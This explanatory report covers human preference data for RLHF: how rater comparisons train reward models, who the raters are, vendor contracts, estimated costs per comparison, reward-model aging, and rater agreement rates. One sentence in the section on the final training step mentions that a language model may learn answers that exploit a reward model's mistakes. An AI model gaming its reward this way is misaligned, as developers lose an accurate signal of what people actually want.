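# Cost, quality and rater expertise as limits on human preference data

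## What is human preference data, and how is it collected?

Human preference data records which of two or more answers to the same prompt a person judged better. Developers of large language models use it in a stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a second model to these judgments so that it can score answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Before RLHF, developers train the language model to predict text and usually fine-tune it on example answers that people wrote. The comparisons add information about qualities that are hard to reduce to rules, such as clarity, tone, or how much caution a question deserves.

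People also find it easier to compare answers than to write them, and many who could not write an ideal answer can still pick the better of two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the field by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives this as a main reason for collecting comparisons. But each comparison takes a person's time and attention, and sometimes specialist knowledge, and developers can buy only a limited amount of these.

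### From one prompt to a trained model

Liu and colleagues use an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on many language models. When asked who the president of South Africa was, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer make up one item of preference data, which does not include the reason for the choice. GPT-4's answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, so researchers need many other pairs to learn which of those features people care about.

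The reward model, which has to extract this from the pairs, usually starts as a copy of a language model. The developer replaces the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the score r of an answer to a given prompt. To fit the scores to people's choices, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

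Suppose answer A scores 3 and answer B scores 2. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Scores of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the gap. A score therefore has meaning only relative to another score, and scores for answers to different prompts are hard to compare. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an account of how Meta trained its social chatbots, describes this problem. The team looked for difficult prompts by picking those with low average scores, but the scores often tracked style, such as answer length, rather than difficulty.

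Training minimizes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. A pick for A slightly widens the gap between their scores, while a pick for B narrows it by more. These changes cancel out when raters pick A 73% of the time. If each pair has only one label, the changes have to cancel out across similar pairs.

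In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested whether such predictions were accurate on comparisons the reward model had not seen. The predicted percentages matched the real ones very closely for a model trained only on judgments of helpfulness. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident. Both checks used answers similar to those in the training data, which matters once RLHF starts to change the answers.

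In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score, which grows as the model's answers drift from those it gave before this step. Without the penalty, the model may learn to give answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the same kind of data, pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

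The reward model also extends a limited number of human judgments to prompts that no human has labeled. OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes raters ranking between four and nine answers at a time; nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs. The rankings covered about 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning step then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, since the reward model scored the answers. Any mistakes the reward model had learned from the raters carried over into this step.

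Developers differ in what they let raters express. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta asked raters how much better the chosen answer was, on four levels from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/ unsure", and trained the reward model to score answers further apart when raters saw a clearer difference. Bai and colleagues also collected the strength of each preference, but used it only to discard the weakest ones and treated the rest equally. A plain forced choice also doesn't record whether the two answers were both good or both bad.

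### Who the raters are

The smallest group of raters is the developer's own staff. Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 comparisons to check their crowd workers' choices, and Meta has user researchers and content specialists chat with new versions of its models. Staff know what the developer wants, but they cannot label enough comparisons. Meta collected more than 1.4 million for Llama 2.

Most of Anthropic's early preference data came from crowd workers, whom developers recruit in large numbers without requiring proof of specialist knowledge. Bai and colleagues hired them on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and on Upwork, a freelancing site. They vetted workers by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were rather than by the quality of their labels. They mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" meant, hoping for the wisdom of the crowd, but roughly 20 people produced about 80%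 of the data.

Other raters are contractors who come through a vendor, a company that recruits and manages them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. It chose them with a screening test that measured sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and skill at spotting harmful answers, rather than knowledge of any subject. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI model that answered questions using a web browser, lists 56 contractors, five of whom provided around half the data. When a few people provide that much of the data, one person's taste can influence the model.

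An expert rater has passed some screen for knowledge of the subject, as when a developer hires programmers to compare code. Some studies screen more strictly than others, which makes them harder to compare. Experts are also harder to book. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that buyers have to reserve work on mathematical reasoning or coding weeks in advance.

Finally, ordinary users also provide preference data. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) describes Arena, a public site for comparing models, where a user enters a prompt, reads two answers and votes for one, for a tie or for "both bad". Many chatbots also have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Nie and colleagues tried five such signals from Meta's users, including emoji reactions and whether the user kept chatting within ten minutes. They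 kept two, and used them only to select training examples. The signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, so the main reward still came from trained raters.

Most public information about how developers hire raters is several years old. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the documentation of six model families from five companies and found useful detail on raters mainly in papers from 2022 and 2023. Later documents disclosed little or nothing. Part of the reason may be a switch to AI feedback, where an AI judge (a language model that compares or scores answers) provides the training signal in place of a human rater. Outsiders do not know the current mix of human and AI labels at the leading developers.

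### How a vendor contract runs

Lambert describes how a buyer purchases preference data. The buyer must first find a vendor willing to take the job quickly, which is hard because vendors are short of capacity and favour large budgets and well-known customers. Buyer and vendor then agree on written instructions, often a long document covering priorities and awkward cases.

The instructions given to raters can reverse a label. OpenAI told raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling InstructGPT's training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. If a user asks for something dangerous, a careful rater could prefer one answer under the first rule and the other under the second. Because a label records a preference under specific instructions, old data reused without those instructions is incomplete.

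Next, the developer calibrates the raters so that they interpret the instructions the same way it does. For WebGPT, for example, OpenAI gave contractors a video and a detailed document, put them through a paid trial of a few hours and checked their work by hand. Its researchers also completed around 100 comparison tasks that every rater had to do, so OpenAI could track how often raters agreed with its researchers and with one another.

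The vendor then delivers the data in weekly batches. Lambert gives the example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, that runs for six weeks. The first weeks are partly spent on further calibration, and buyers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches. The buyer trains on each batch as it arrives, checks how the model changed, and tells the vendor what to fix. This works only if the buyer's training and evaluation software is ready before the first delivery. Lambert hopes to see the model improving by week four or five. In week six, a team new to the process may still be paying for comparisons between answers from a model it does not trust.

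One version of Meta's chatbot overused emojis, and engagement suffered. Nie and colleagues changed the raters' guidelines and the mix of data, and later versions used fewer emojis. In general, however, they changed the guidelines as little as possible, because labels made under different rules can contradict each other when a reward model trains on them together.

### Agreement, noise and bias

Researchers usually check labels first by measuring the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters, or two pools of raters, give the same label. Two people flipping coins would agree on half of all two-way choices, so researchers often report chance-corrected agreement, which measures how far agreement exceeds the level expected by chance. Even careful raters can't be expected to agree every time. For the pair with a score gap of 1, if two raters each independently choose A with probability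 0.73, they will agree only about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²).

Noise is error that varies from label to label, such as a misread sentence or an accidental click. With enough labels, it tends to average out. Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair, then trained one reward model only on the unanimous pairs and another on all pairs, using one of the three labels at random for each. On held-out unanimous pairs, both models were correct about 71% of the time, up from 67% before training. The random-label set was larger because it included the disputed pairs, so the extra data may have made up for some of the noise. The researchers caution that judgments about facts may need stricter agreement than judgments about what is engaging.

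Bias is error in a consistent direction, so averaging over more raters does not remove it. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowd workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Ten more raters who do not click on links will make the same mistake, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn to score answers with links higher. Raters can also disagree because their preferences differ, which is neither noise nor bias. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too wordy, where both have reported their preference correctly.

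### Why preference data ages

A reward model learns from raters' comparisons of answers written by a particular version of a language model. RLHF then changes the language model, so its answers become less like the ones the reward model learned from, and the scores become less reliable. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why more data from the old version may not help. A reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly will learn the best approximation for the answers it has seen, which may not suit the new ones. Similarly, a straight line that fits one stretch of a curve well can miss the next stretch badly, and adding more points from the first stretch would not correct it.

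Nie and colleagues measured the effect at Meta in late 2024. They tested successive reward models on four batches of comparisons, including some that raters labelled after a model's training data ended. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model picked the same answer as the rater; guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model trained on data up to | 23 Sept. batch | 18 Oct. batch | 18 Nov. batch | 29 Dec. batch |
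|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Within a month, the September reward model had lost about 15 points on finished conversations that raters read. Where raters chatted with the model live, the September reward model scored 61% on its own batch and between 50% and 51% on later ones, which is no better than random guessing. The drop probably has more than one cause, since the users' prompts may have changed between batches as well as the model's answers.

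In the bottom row, the December model, trained on all the data, still did well on the September comparisons. The old labels were still correct, and had "aged" only in the sense that they contained too little information about the newer answers.

An out-of-date or over-used reward model can be misleading. A reward model trained on user conversations scored one of Meta's updates above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, but in a live test, the measure of how deeply users engaged fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

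The standard remedy is to collect new comparisons as the model changes. Meta gathered them weekly for Llama 2, using the latest version of the model before each new round of training, and Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly once a week with fresh labels. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, in which Meta trained its reward models on all the preference data collected so far but used only the latest batches for DPO. OpenAI was less strict with InstructGPT, where most comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Lambert considers the need for fresh answers an important assumption of the whole process, but concedes that it is poorly documented. A developer who accepts this assumption has to pay raters again for each round of training.

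## What does human preference data cost?

Paying raters again for each round of training matters because human labels are expensive. Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, another chapter of his book, that in 2026 a single human preference costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent. If both human figures are treated as prices per comparison, the 1.4 million comparisons that Meta gathered for Llama 2 would cost roughly $1.4 million to $14 million. The $500,000 vendor contract that Lambert calls small would buy between 50,000 and 500,000 comparisons, before any are discarded.

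Lambert doesn't break this range down, but most of the money pays for people's time, so we can estimate the price from what raters earn and how long they take.

### From hourly pay to the price of a comparison

Five quantities set the cost of one usable comparison:

cost = votes per item × hours per vote × hourly pay × (1 + vendor margin) / share of items kept

An item here is one pair of answers, and each rater who judges it casts one vote. The vendor margin is what the vendor adds to the raters' pay to cover recruiting, checking and profit. The last term spreads the cost of discarded items over the ones the buyer keeps, since a buyer who keeps 80 items out of 100 still pays for all 100.

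The table applies the formula to a crowd worker and an expert rater. Only the hourly pay comes from published figures. The other inputs are assumptions, chosen to be plausible and easy to change.

| | Crowd worker | Expert rater |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $20 | $111 |
| Time per vote (assumption) | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Raters' pay per item, with 3 votes (assumption) | $5.00 | $111.00 |
| With a 50% vendor margin (assumption) | $7.50 | $166.50 |
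| Per usable comparison, with 80% kept (assumption) | about $9.40 | about $208 |
| For 50,000 usable comparisons | about $0.47 million | about $10.4 million |

The expert comparison costs 22 times as much. Higher pay accounts for a factor of 5.6, and the remaining factor of 4 comes from assuming that the expert takes four times as long. If the expert needed only five minutes, the comparison would cost $52. Five minutes might be realistic for a lawyer choosing the clearer of two summaries, but less so for a doctor who has to look up a guideline before deciding which of two treatment plans is safer.

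A person involved in an OpenAI project told The Information that the company paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer difficult scientific questions, and that each question took about two hours (*Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*). That is about $200 in wages per answer, although the work involved writing answers rather than comparing them.

The buyer chooses how many votes to collect per pair, and Meta used three for its social chatbots. With one vote, the two prices fall to about $3.10 and $69. Whether the extra votes are worth paying for depends on how much accuracy they add. The formula also gives the $1 at the low end of Lambert's range, for one generalist's vote that takes two minutes at $20 an hour, with the same 50% margin and nothing discarded. Three slower votes and some discarded data bring the price close to $10.

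There is some evidence for the 50% margin. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, reports in its profile *Mercor* that contractors receive 60–70% of the gross revenue of Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to train AI models. This means Mercor adds 43–67% to their pay. In *When you go from $2 million a month to $2 million*, Mercor engineers Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026) write that the company pays out over $2 million a day and earlier in the year passed $1 billion in annualized revenue (its recent pace projected over a full year). Those figures imply that contractors receive about 73% of revenue, for a margin of 37%. The payout and revenue figures are both lower bounds, so this is only a rough check, and other vendors may charge quite different margins.

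The share of items kept is harder to estimate because buyers rarely publish how much they discard. If a buyer kept half the items instead of 80%, the crowd comparison would cost $15 and the expert comparison $333.

At the table's prices, Lambert's $500,000 contract would buy about 53,000 crowd comparisons or 2,400 expert ones. A dataset as large as Llama 2's would cost around $290 million if experts labeled all of it. Developers who want expert judgment therefore have to decide which prompts need it.

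### What raters earn

The $20 for crowd workers is within the $12 to $25 an hour that Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* gives for entry-level work, including "generalist RLHF rating". The guide's average for all AI trainers is $31 in early 2026, with $25 to $53 for mid-level work and $75 to $200 or more for expert work. These are estimates from job sites such as Glassdoor and ZipRecruiter and from Mercor's own openings, so they mostly reflect advertised pay. Mercor also wants people to apply, which may bias its figures upward.

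Mercor is inconsistent about where preference work belongs on this scale. Its guide *AI Trainer Salary* lists generalist rating as entry-level but also puts RLHF tasks at $31 to $40 an hour. Another Mercor guide, *What is an AI Trainer?*, gives $25 to $50 for comparing answers and explaining the decision. Part of the difference may be that explaining a decision takes more skill than clicking on an answer. At $40 an hour, the crowd comparison in the table would cost $18.75 instead of $9.40.

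The $111 figure for experts comes from an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* ("How much doctors and lawyers earn for training AI"). The article took it from Mercor's page for experts, which listed it as the average rate. It also cites a Fast Company interview in which Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said the average was around $125. Both numbers therefore come from Mercor. A May 2026 version of Mercor's expert page showed no average, and by November the company's home page gave an "average contracted rate" of $90.

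Other reported averages fall in between or slightly below. Fortune (2026) found an average of $86 on Mercor's website in January, and postings from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. Ben's Bites, a technology newsletter, links to a Financial Times profile that gives an average of $95 and up to $375 for radiologists. The spread from $86 to $125 could reflect rising pay, a changing mix of jobs or different ways of averaging. For example, the average contracted rate can differ from average pay per hour worked, because a specialist on $300 an hour may work two hours a week while a generalist on $30 works forty.

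Advertised maximums are a poor guide to typical pay. A Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint lists rates of up to $250 an hour for a dermatologist, $150 for a poet and $45 for a video editor. The doctors' network in the Swedish report advertises $110 to $250, while the range for lawyers is $60 to $150. The highest rate here is in the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), and it would raise the cost of the table's expert comparison to $1,875.

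Rates for similar work also vary widely between vendors. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiled from public listings, covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. Among law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, the median advertised rate was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. For medicine and nursing, it was $180 at Handshake AI and $37 at Invisible. Some of this gap must come from different jobs under the same heading, and the listings don't show whether anyone took the work at the advertised rate. The next table keeps the earlier assumptions for experts and changes only the pay.

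| Hourly pay | What the figure is | Per usable comparison | For 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24 | Lowest vendor median, law, medicine and finance (advertised) | $45 | $2.3 million |
| $90 | Mercor's average contracted rate, November 2026 | $169 | $8.4 million |
| $111 | Mercor's average in the Swedish report | $208 | $10.4 million |
| $125 | Average according to Foody | $234 | $11.7 million |
| $300 | Highest vendor median, law, medicine and finance (advertised) | $563 | $28.1 million |

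Uncertainty about Mercor's average thus changes the budget by a few million dollars, while the choice of vendor and the definition of an expert could change it more than tenfold.

There is much less information on what people actually received. Besides OpenAI's $100 an hour, Dagens PS relays two accounts from Fast Company. An Italian lawyer said his legal assignments started at around $80 an hour, and a doctor said the work matched his medical pay. Both are near the advertised ranges. The Finnish broadcaster Yle reported on a company that promised Swedish-speaking labelers €26 an hour or more, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as about €3. Paying raters less than advertised doesn't necessarily save the buyer money, because the vendor may keep the difference.

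Developers have been moving towards more expensive raters for some years. When they began to train models on harder mathematics and science, they hired doctors, lawyers and PhDs at $50 to $100 an hour, according to Sacra's *LinkedIn for data labelers*. The head of one AI platform company told Fortune (2024) that "you now need a lawyer to label stuff" and called it "a crazy use of legal hours".

### Human data against computing power

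In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang estimate that data labeling cost about 3.1 times as much as computation for leading models in 2024. They added up the estimated revenues of large labeling vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, and compared the total with the combined published computing costs of training six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-405B.

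The two sums cover very different things. A vendor's revenue includes everything it sold that year to any customer, which can include example answers, test questions, safety checks and labels for self-driving cars as well as preference data. Some of that data may never have reached a finished model. The computing sum, as Zhu and Kang explain in their footnotes, covers only the final training runs and excludes earlier research and the cost of building the data centers. A fair comparison would be between the cost of all the data and the cost of all the computing, or between the cost of the data in the final model and the cost of its final training run.

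OpenAI expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025, and possibly $19 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* cites a separate forecast that the company would spend $500 million on training data in one year. On these numbers, training costs at least 18 times as much as data. The forecasts may cover different years, and neither is an audited account, but the resulting error is unlikely to be so large that data actually costs three times as much as training.

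Zhu and Kang's total leaves out some human data, such as work by a developer's own staff. The revenue estimates are also uncertain. Zhu and Kang cite a Bloomberg figure of about $870 million for Scale AI in 2024, whereas Sacra gives $950 million in one article and $1.5 billion in another, *Models Reduce Edge Case Checks 100x*.

Zhu and Kang's claim that labeling costs rose 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs rose 1.3-fold, is harder to defend. Sacra puts Scale AI's annualized revenue in 2023 at about $760 million. Even if that were the whole market, 88-fold growth would have produced a market of about $67 billion a year later, far above any of these estimates. Zhu and Kang concede that Mercor, which started from almost nothing, accounts for most of the increase and that such rates won't last. They may have averaged the growth rates of individual companies, which would let one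 tiny newcomer dominate the result.

Zhu and Kang also give two case studies. The reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about $500,000 of computing and about 140,000 training samples. They assume that a human-made sample would cost $100, so the data would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, they estimate that 600 annotations would cost $60,000, compared with $360 for computing. They point out that the data would still cost more than the computing even if their price per item were ten times too high.

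But Zhu and Kang assumed the $100 in both cases, and MiniMax doesn't report what it spent on labeling. The first case therefore shows what human-made data would have cost, and a sum that large gives a developer reason to get the data some other way. Both models also learned largely from problems whose answers software can check, which aren't preference data. Zhu and Kang's argument therefore supports a narrower claim than their title makes, that expert labels can easily cost more than computing for a small team adapting an existing model. At the largest developers, the evidence suggests that computing costs more.

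### What the largest developers spend

According to a figure that circulates in the industry, each leading developer spends about $1 billion a year on human data. One version is an estimate by the chief executive of Labelbox, which sells such data to developers and benefits if the market looks large. OpenAI's reported figure for training data of every kind is $500 million, half as much.

Journalists have reported a similar total. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article in The Verge, says there are no good statistics, but that investors and insiders roughly estimated the total at over $10 billion for the year, most of it from about five companies. Split evenly among them, that would be up to $2 billion each. The project's Online Journalism Awards entry, *The invisible labor of AI*, repeats the $10 billion estimate and is not a second source.

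Vendors' revenues offer a partial check on the insiders' $10 billion estimate. According to Sacra, Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies around $360 million for 2025. Scale AI expected $2 billion in revenue that year, according to the Bloomberg report that Zhu and Kang quote, and Surge AI has passed $1 billion, according to Dagens PS. The three total roughly $3.4 billion, about a third of the estimate. Smaller vendors and the developers' own staff would account for some of the rest, but the estimate may also have been too high.

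Spending has grown since then. Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualized gross revenue reached $3 billion at the end of October 2026. Two people familiar with Handshake's finances told The Information that its annualized revenue from AI training has risen from $550 million in January to nearly $1 billion. These totals make it plausible that one of the biggest buyers is spending $1 billion or more in 2026, though this is still undocumented.

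None of these totals separates out preference data, which is probably a small part of them. At the prices above, $1 billion would buy 4.8 million expert comparisons or more than 100 million crowd comparisons, while Llama 2 used 1.4 million. Much of the work vendors now describe is something other than collecting preferences. Mercor's experts write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answers. The company also sells benchmarks and simulated workplaces in which models practice tasks.

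### Costs that are not wages

A shortage of experts can delay a project even when the buyer has enough money. Under the assumptions in the first table, 50,000 usable expert comparisons take 62,500 hours of work. To finish within a six-week contract, a vendor would need about 260 experts working full time, but few experts do. Mercor pays $14 million a week to some 30,000 contractors, which is about $470 each, or roughly five hours of work at $90 an hour. At five hours a week, the same job needs about 2,000 qualified people. Foody told Fast Company that developers want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. He has reason to stress the shortage, but buyers' long lead times suggest it is real.

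The advance booking that Lambert describes also makes orders hard to postpone, a drawback that doesn't appear on the invoice. Suppose a developer realizes that its next model, due in a month, would provide better answers to compare. It can't postpone the order until then, because the vendor has promised those raters to someone else. It can either have raters compare answers from a model it is about to replace, or give up its place and wait.

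A buyer also has to manage the vendor. Lambert describes data companies repeatedly delivering what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Standard contracts often forbid the buyer to publicly release the data or things made from it. He adds that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Academic groups and small companies therefore can't reuse what others have paid for, and many skip human data altogether.

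Someone also has to check that the labels really come from humans. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly because it has caught some of them using AI to critique the AI, a spokeswoman said in the Wall Street Journal story. Sacra also cites reports of manipulated bonus payments and of suspected North Korean contractors in Mercor's network. After hackers broke into Mercor's systems, Meta paused all its work with the company while it investigated. A developer that relies on a single vendor could fall behind schedule because of a problem at that vendor.

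Better models also raise costs, at least where experts are paid to find their weaknesses. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, writes problems for Surge AI that he is convinced no model will solve for two years. Dagens PS reports that he has then entered one into the latest ChatGPT and received the answer half an hour later. In the formula, the share of items kept falls while the hourly pay stays the same. Comparisons may also cost more when both answers are so good that even an expert needs longer to find the difference, although no direct measurements of this are at hand.

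Buyers also pay for data they never use. Comparisons that don't fit directly into the buyer's training software often go stale before anyone can train on them. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that did not contribute to a final model, and he regards this as a normal cost of doing business. Vendors often discount the first batches to win a customer, so a team that budgets from its first invoice may underestimate the later ones.

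Collecting new comparisons for each round of training multiplies the cost. If a developer trained for six rounds, as Llama 3 did, and bought 50,000 new comparisons for each, it would pay about $2.8 million for crowd labels or $62 million for expert ones. This is an upper estimate for a program of that size, since earlier labels are still partly useful and later rounds can be smaller. If experts labeled only the hardest prompts, making up a tenth of the comparisons, and crowd workers labeled the rest, the six rounds would cost about $8.8 million.

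## How often do raters agree, and what does disagreement mean?

The accuracy gained from extra votes depends on why raters disagree. More votes will usually correct the label if some raters misread an answer, but will only show which group is larger if raters want different things from an answer.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to compare summaries of Reddit posts. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, pick out two of these comparisons. For a post about dating a married man, all 22 raters chose the same summary. For one about a road trip across the United States, the raters split 11 to 11.

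### Published agreement rates

According to Gooding and Mansoor, pairs of OpenAI's raters agreed on 72% of comparisons on average. OpenAI's researchers agreed more often when the two summaries were more different. They agreed on about 65% of comparisons when both summaries came from the same model, and about 80% when a person had written one of them. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed on about 95%. Discussion can bring out a detail that someone missed, but people also give in to confident colleagues, so we can't tell how many of the first disagreements were mistakes.

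*TaP* (2025), a more recent paper that describes a way to generate preference data automatically, reports a similar rate. Human raters judged 300 randomly chosen pairs of answers and agreed on nearly 80%.

To correct such rates for chance, researchers usually calculate Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When two labels are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, so 72% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.44. Chance agreement is higher when one label dominates. If two raters each call 90% of prompts harmless, they will agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), and 85% raw agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17.

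Many datasets also record how strongly a rater prefers an answer. For these, researchers use a weighted kappa, which penalizes strong preferences in opposite directions more than slight ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated it in *Diverging Preferences* for two datasets made up mostly of real users' requests. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and could call a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the difference between the scores served as the preference. The weighted kappa was low for both datasets, at 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

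Agreement was much higher in HelpSteer2's successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), with a weighted kappa of 0.89. NVIDIA collected about 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed experience as software engineers, and raters of the 13 languages other than English had to be fluent. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-point scale with no option for a tie, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not use a language model.

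| Who was compared | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's raters, 2020 | Summaries of Reddit posts | 72% |
| OpenAI's researchers, hardest pairs | Two summaries from one model | about 65% |
| OpenAI's researchers, easiest pairs | A model's summary against a person's | about 80% |
| Human raters in *TaP* | Answers from two language models | nearly 80% |
| MultiPref raters (Zhang and colleagues) | Open-ended requests | weighted kappa 0.27 |
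| HelpSteer2 raters (Zhang and colleagues) | Open-ended requests | weighted kappa 0.39 |
| HelpSteer3 raters (Wang and colleagues), after filtering | General, science, code and multilingual requests | weighted kappa 0.89 |

The last row isn't comparable with the others, because Wang and colleagues calculated the kappa after removing much of the disagreement. For each pair, they kept only the three votes closest to one another, then dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3.

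Suppose three raters ignore the answers and choose at random among the six options. Of the 216 possible combinations of votes, 60 (28%) pass such a filter, and the weighted kappa on the remaining pairs is about 0.8. Wang and colleagues' raters did much better than random choice, since reward models trained on their labels beat the best earlier ones by about ten percentage points on two standard tests. But a kappa of 0.89 after filtering is weak evidence of how often raters agreed beforehand. The share of pairs that the filter removed would be more informative.

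Agreement between raters in HelpSteer2, measured by weighted kappa, is 0.39 with all votes included, while Wang and colleagues report 0.88 for a filtered version. Filtering may not explain the whole gap, because raters scored the answers separately for the lower figure and compared them directly for the higher one.

The vendor can also affect the labels. Scale AI's raters, who handled general, science and coding requests, mostly chose "better" rather than "slightly better". Translated's raters, who handled multilingual requests, gave many more judgments near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its raters to express stronger preferences, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, leaving less difference between the answers. A reward model trained on preference strength could learn the vendor's rating habits along with the raters'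 views.

### What extra votes buy

Standard reward modeling, as Liu and colleagues describe it, treats each label as a noisy reading of one underlying score. In the simplest version, every pair has a right answer, and each rater independently picks the wrong one with probability e. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

Agreement of 72% then implies an error rate of about 17%. A majority of three raters is wrong when at least two of them err, which has a probability of 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or about 7.5%.

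| Agreement between two raters | Kappa, with equally common labels | Error, one vote | Error, majority of three | Error, majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.30 | 23% | 13% | 8% |
| 72% | 0.44 | 17% | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 11% | 3.5% | 1.2% |

The OpenAI data allows a rough test of this model. Gooding and Mansoor report that taking the majority of three raters raised agreement from 72% to 77%. If OpenAI compared that majority with one more person who errs equally often, the model predicts 78%. If instead everyone agreed on 44% of pairs and the other 56% were coin tosses, two raters would still agree 72% of the time, but using a majority of three would leave agreement with the extra person at 72%. The reported 77% is much closer to 78%, so the extra votes probably did make the labels more reliable.

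Still, some pairs must be much harder than others. If raters erred 17% of the time on every pair, a group of 22 would split 11 to 11 about once in 3,500 pairs. The dataset's 64,832 judgments are enough for fewer than 3,000 pairs with that many votes, so the even split in the road-trip example would be surprising. Extra votes are then most useful for pairs of medium difficulty, because clear pairs don't need them and evenly balanced pairs have no majority to find.

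Even where extra votes help, a developer may do better to spend the money on more pairs. Information theory measures how much a noisy answer reveals about a yes-or-no question, from 0 bits (nothing) to 1 bit (everything). With a 17% error rate, one vote provides about 0.35 bits. Three votes on three different pairs provide 1.04 bits in total, while the majority label from three votes on a single pair provides 0.61. This comparison assumes that the additional pairs are as useful as the first and cost almost nothing to generate. Consistent with this, Meta found that a reward model trained on one random vote per pair did as well as one trained on fewer, unanimous pairs. Several votes per pair make more sense for a test set, where a wrong label can make a good model look bad.

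The calculation is too optimistic when raters share a mistake, as Anthropic's crowd workers did when they preferred answers with broken links. Suppose a feature like this fools every rater on 10% of pairs. The raters all agree on those pairs, so if overall agreement is still 72%, each rater must err on 19% of the rest. A single vote is then wrong on 27% of all pairs instead of 17%, and a majority vote of three is wrong on 19% instead of 7.5%. A developer couldn't detect this from the agreement rate alone, because it is 72% in both cases.

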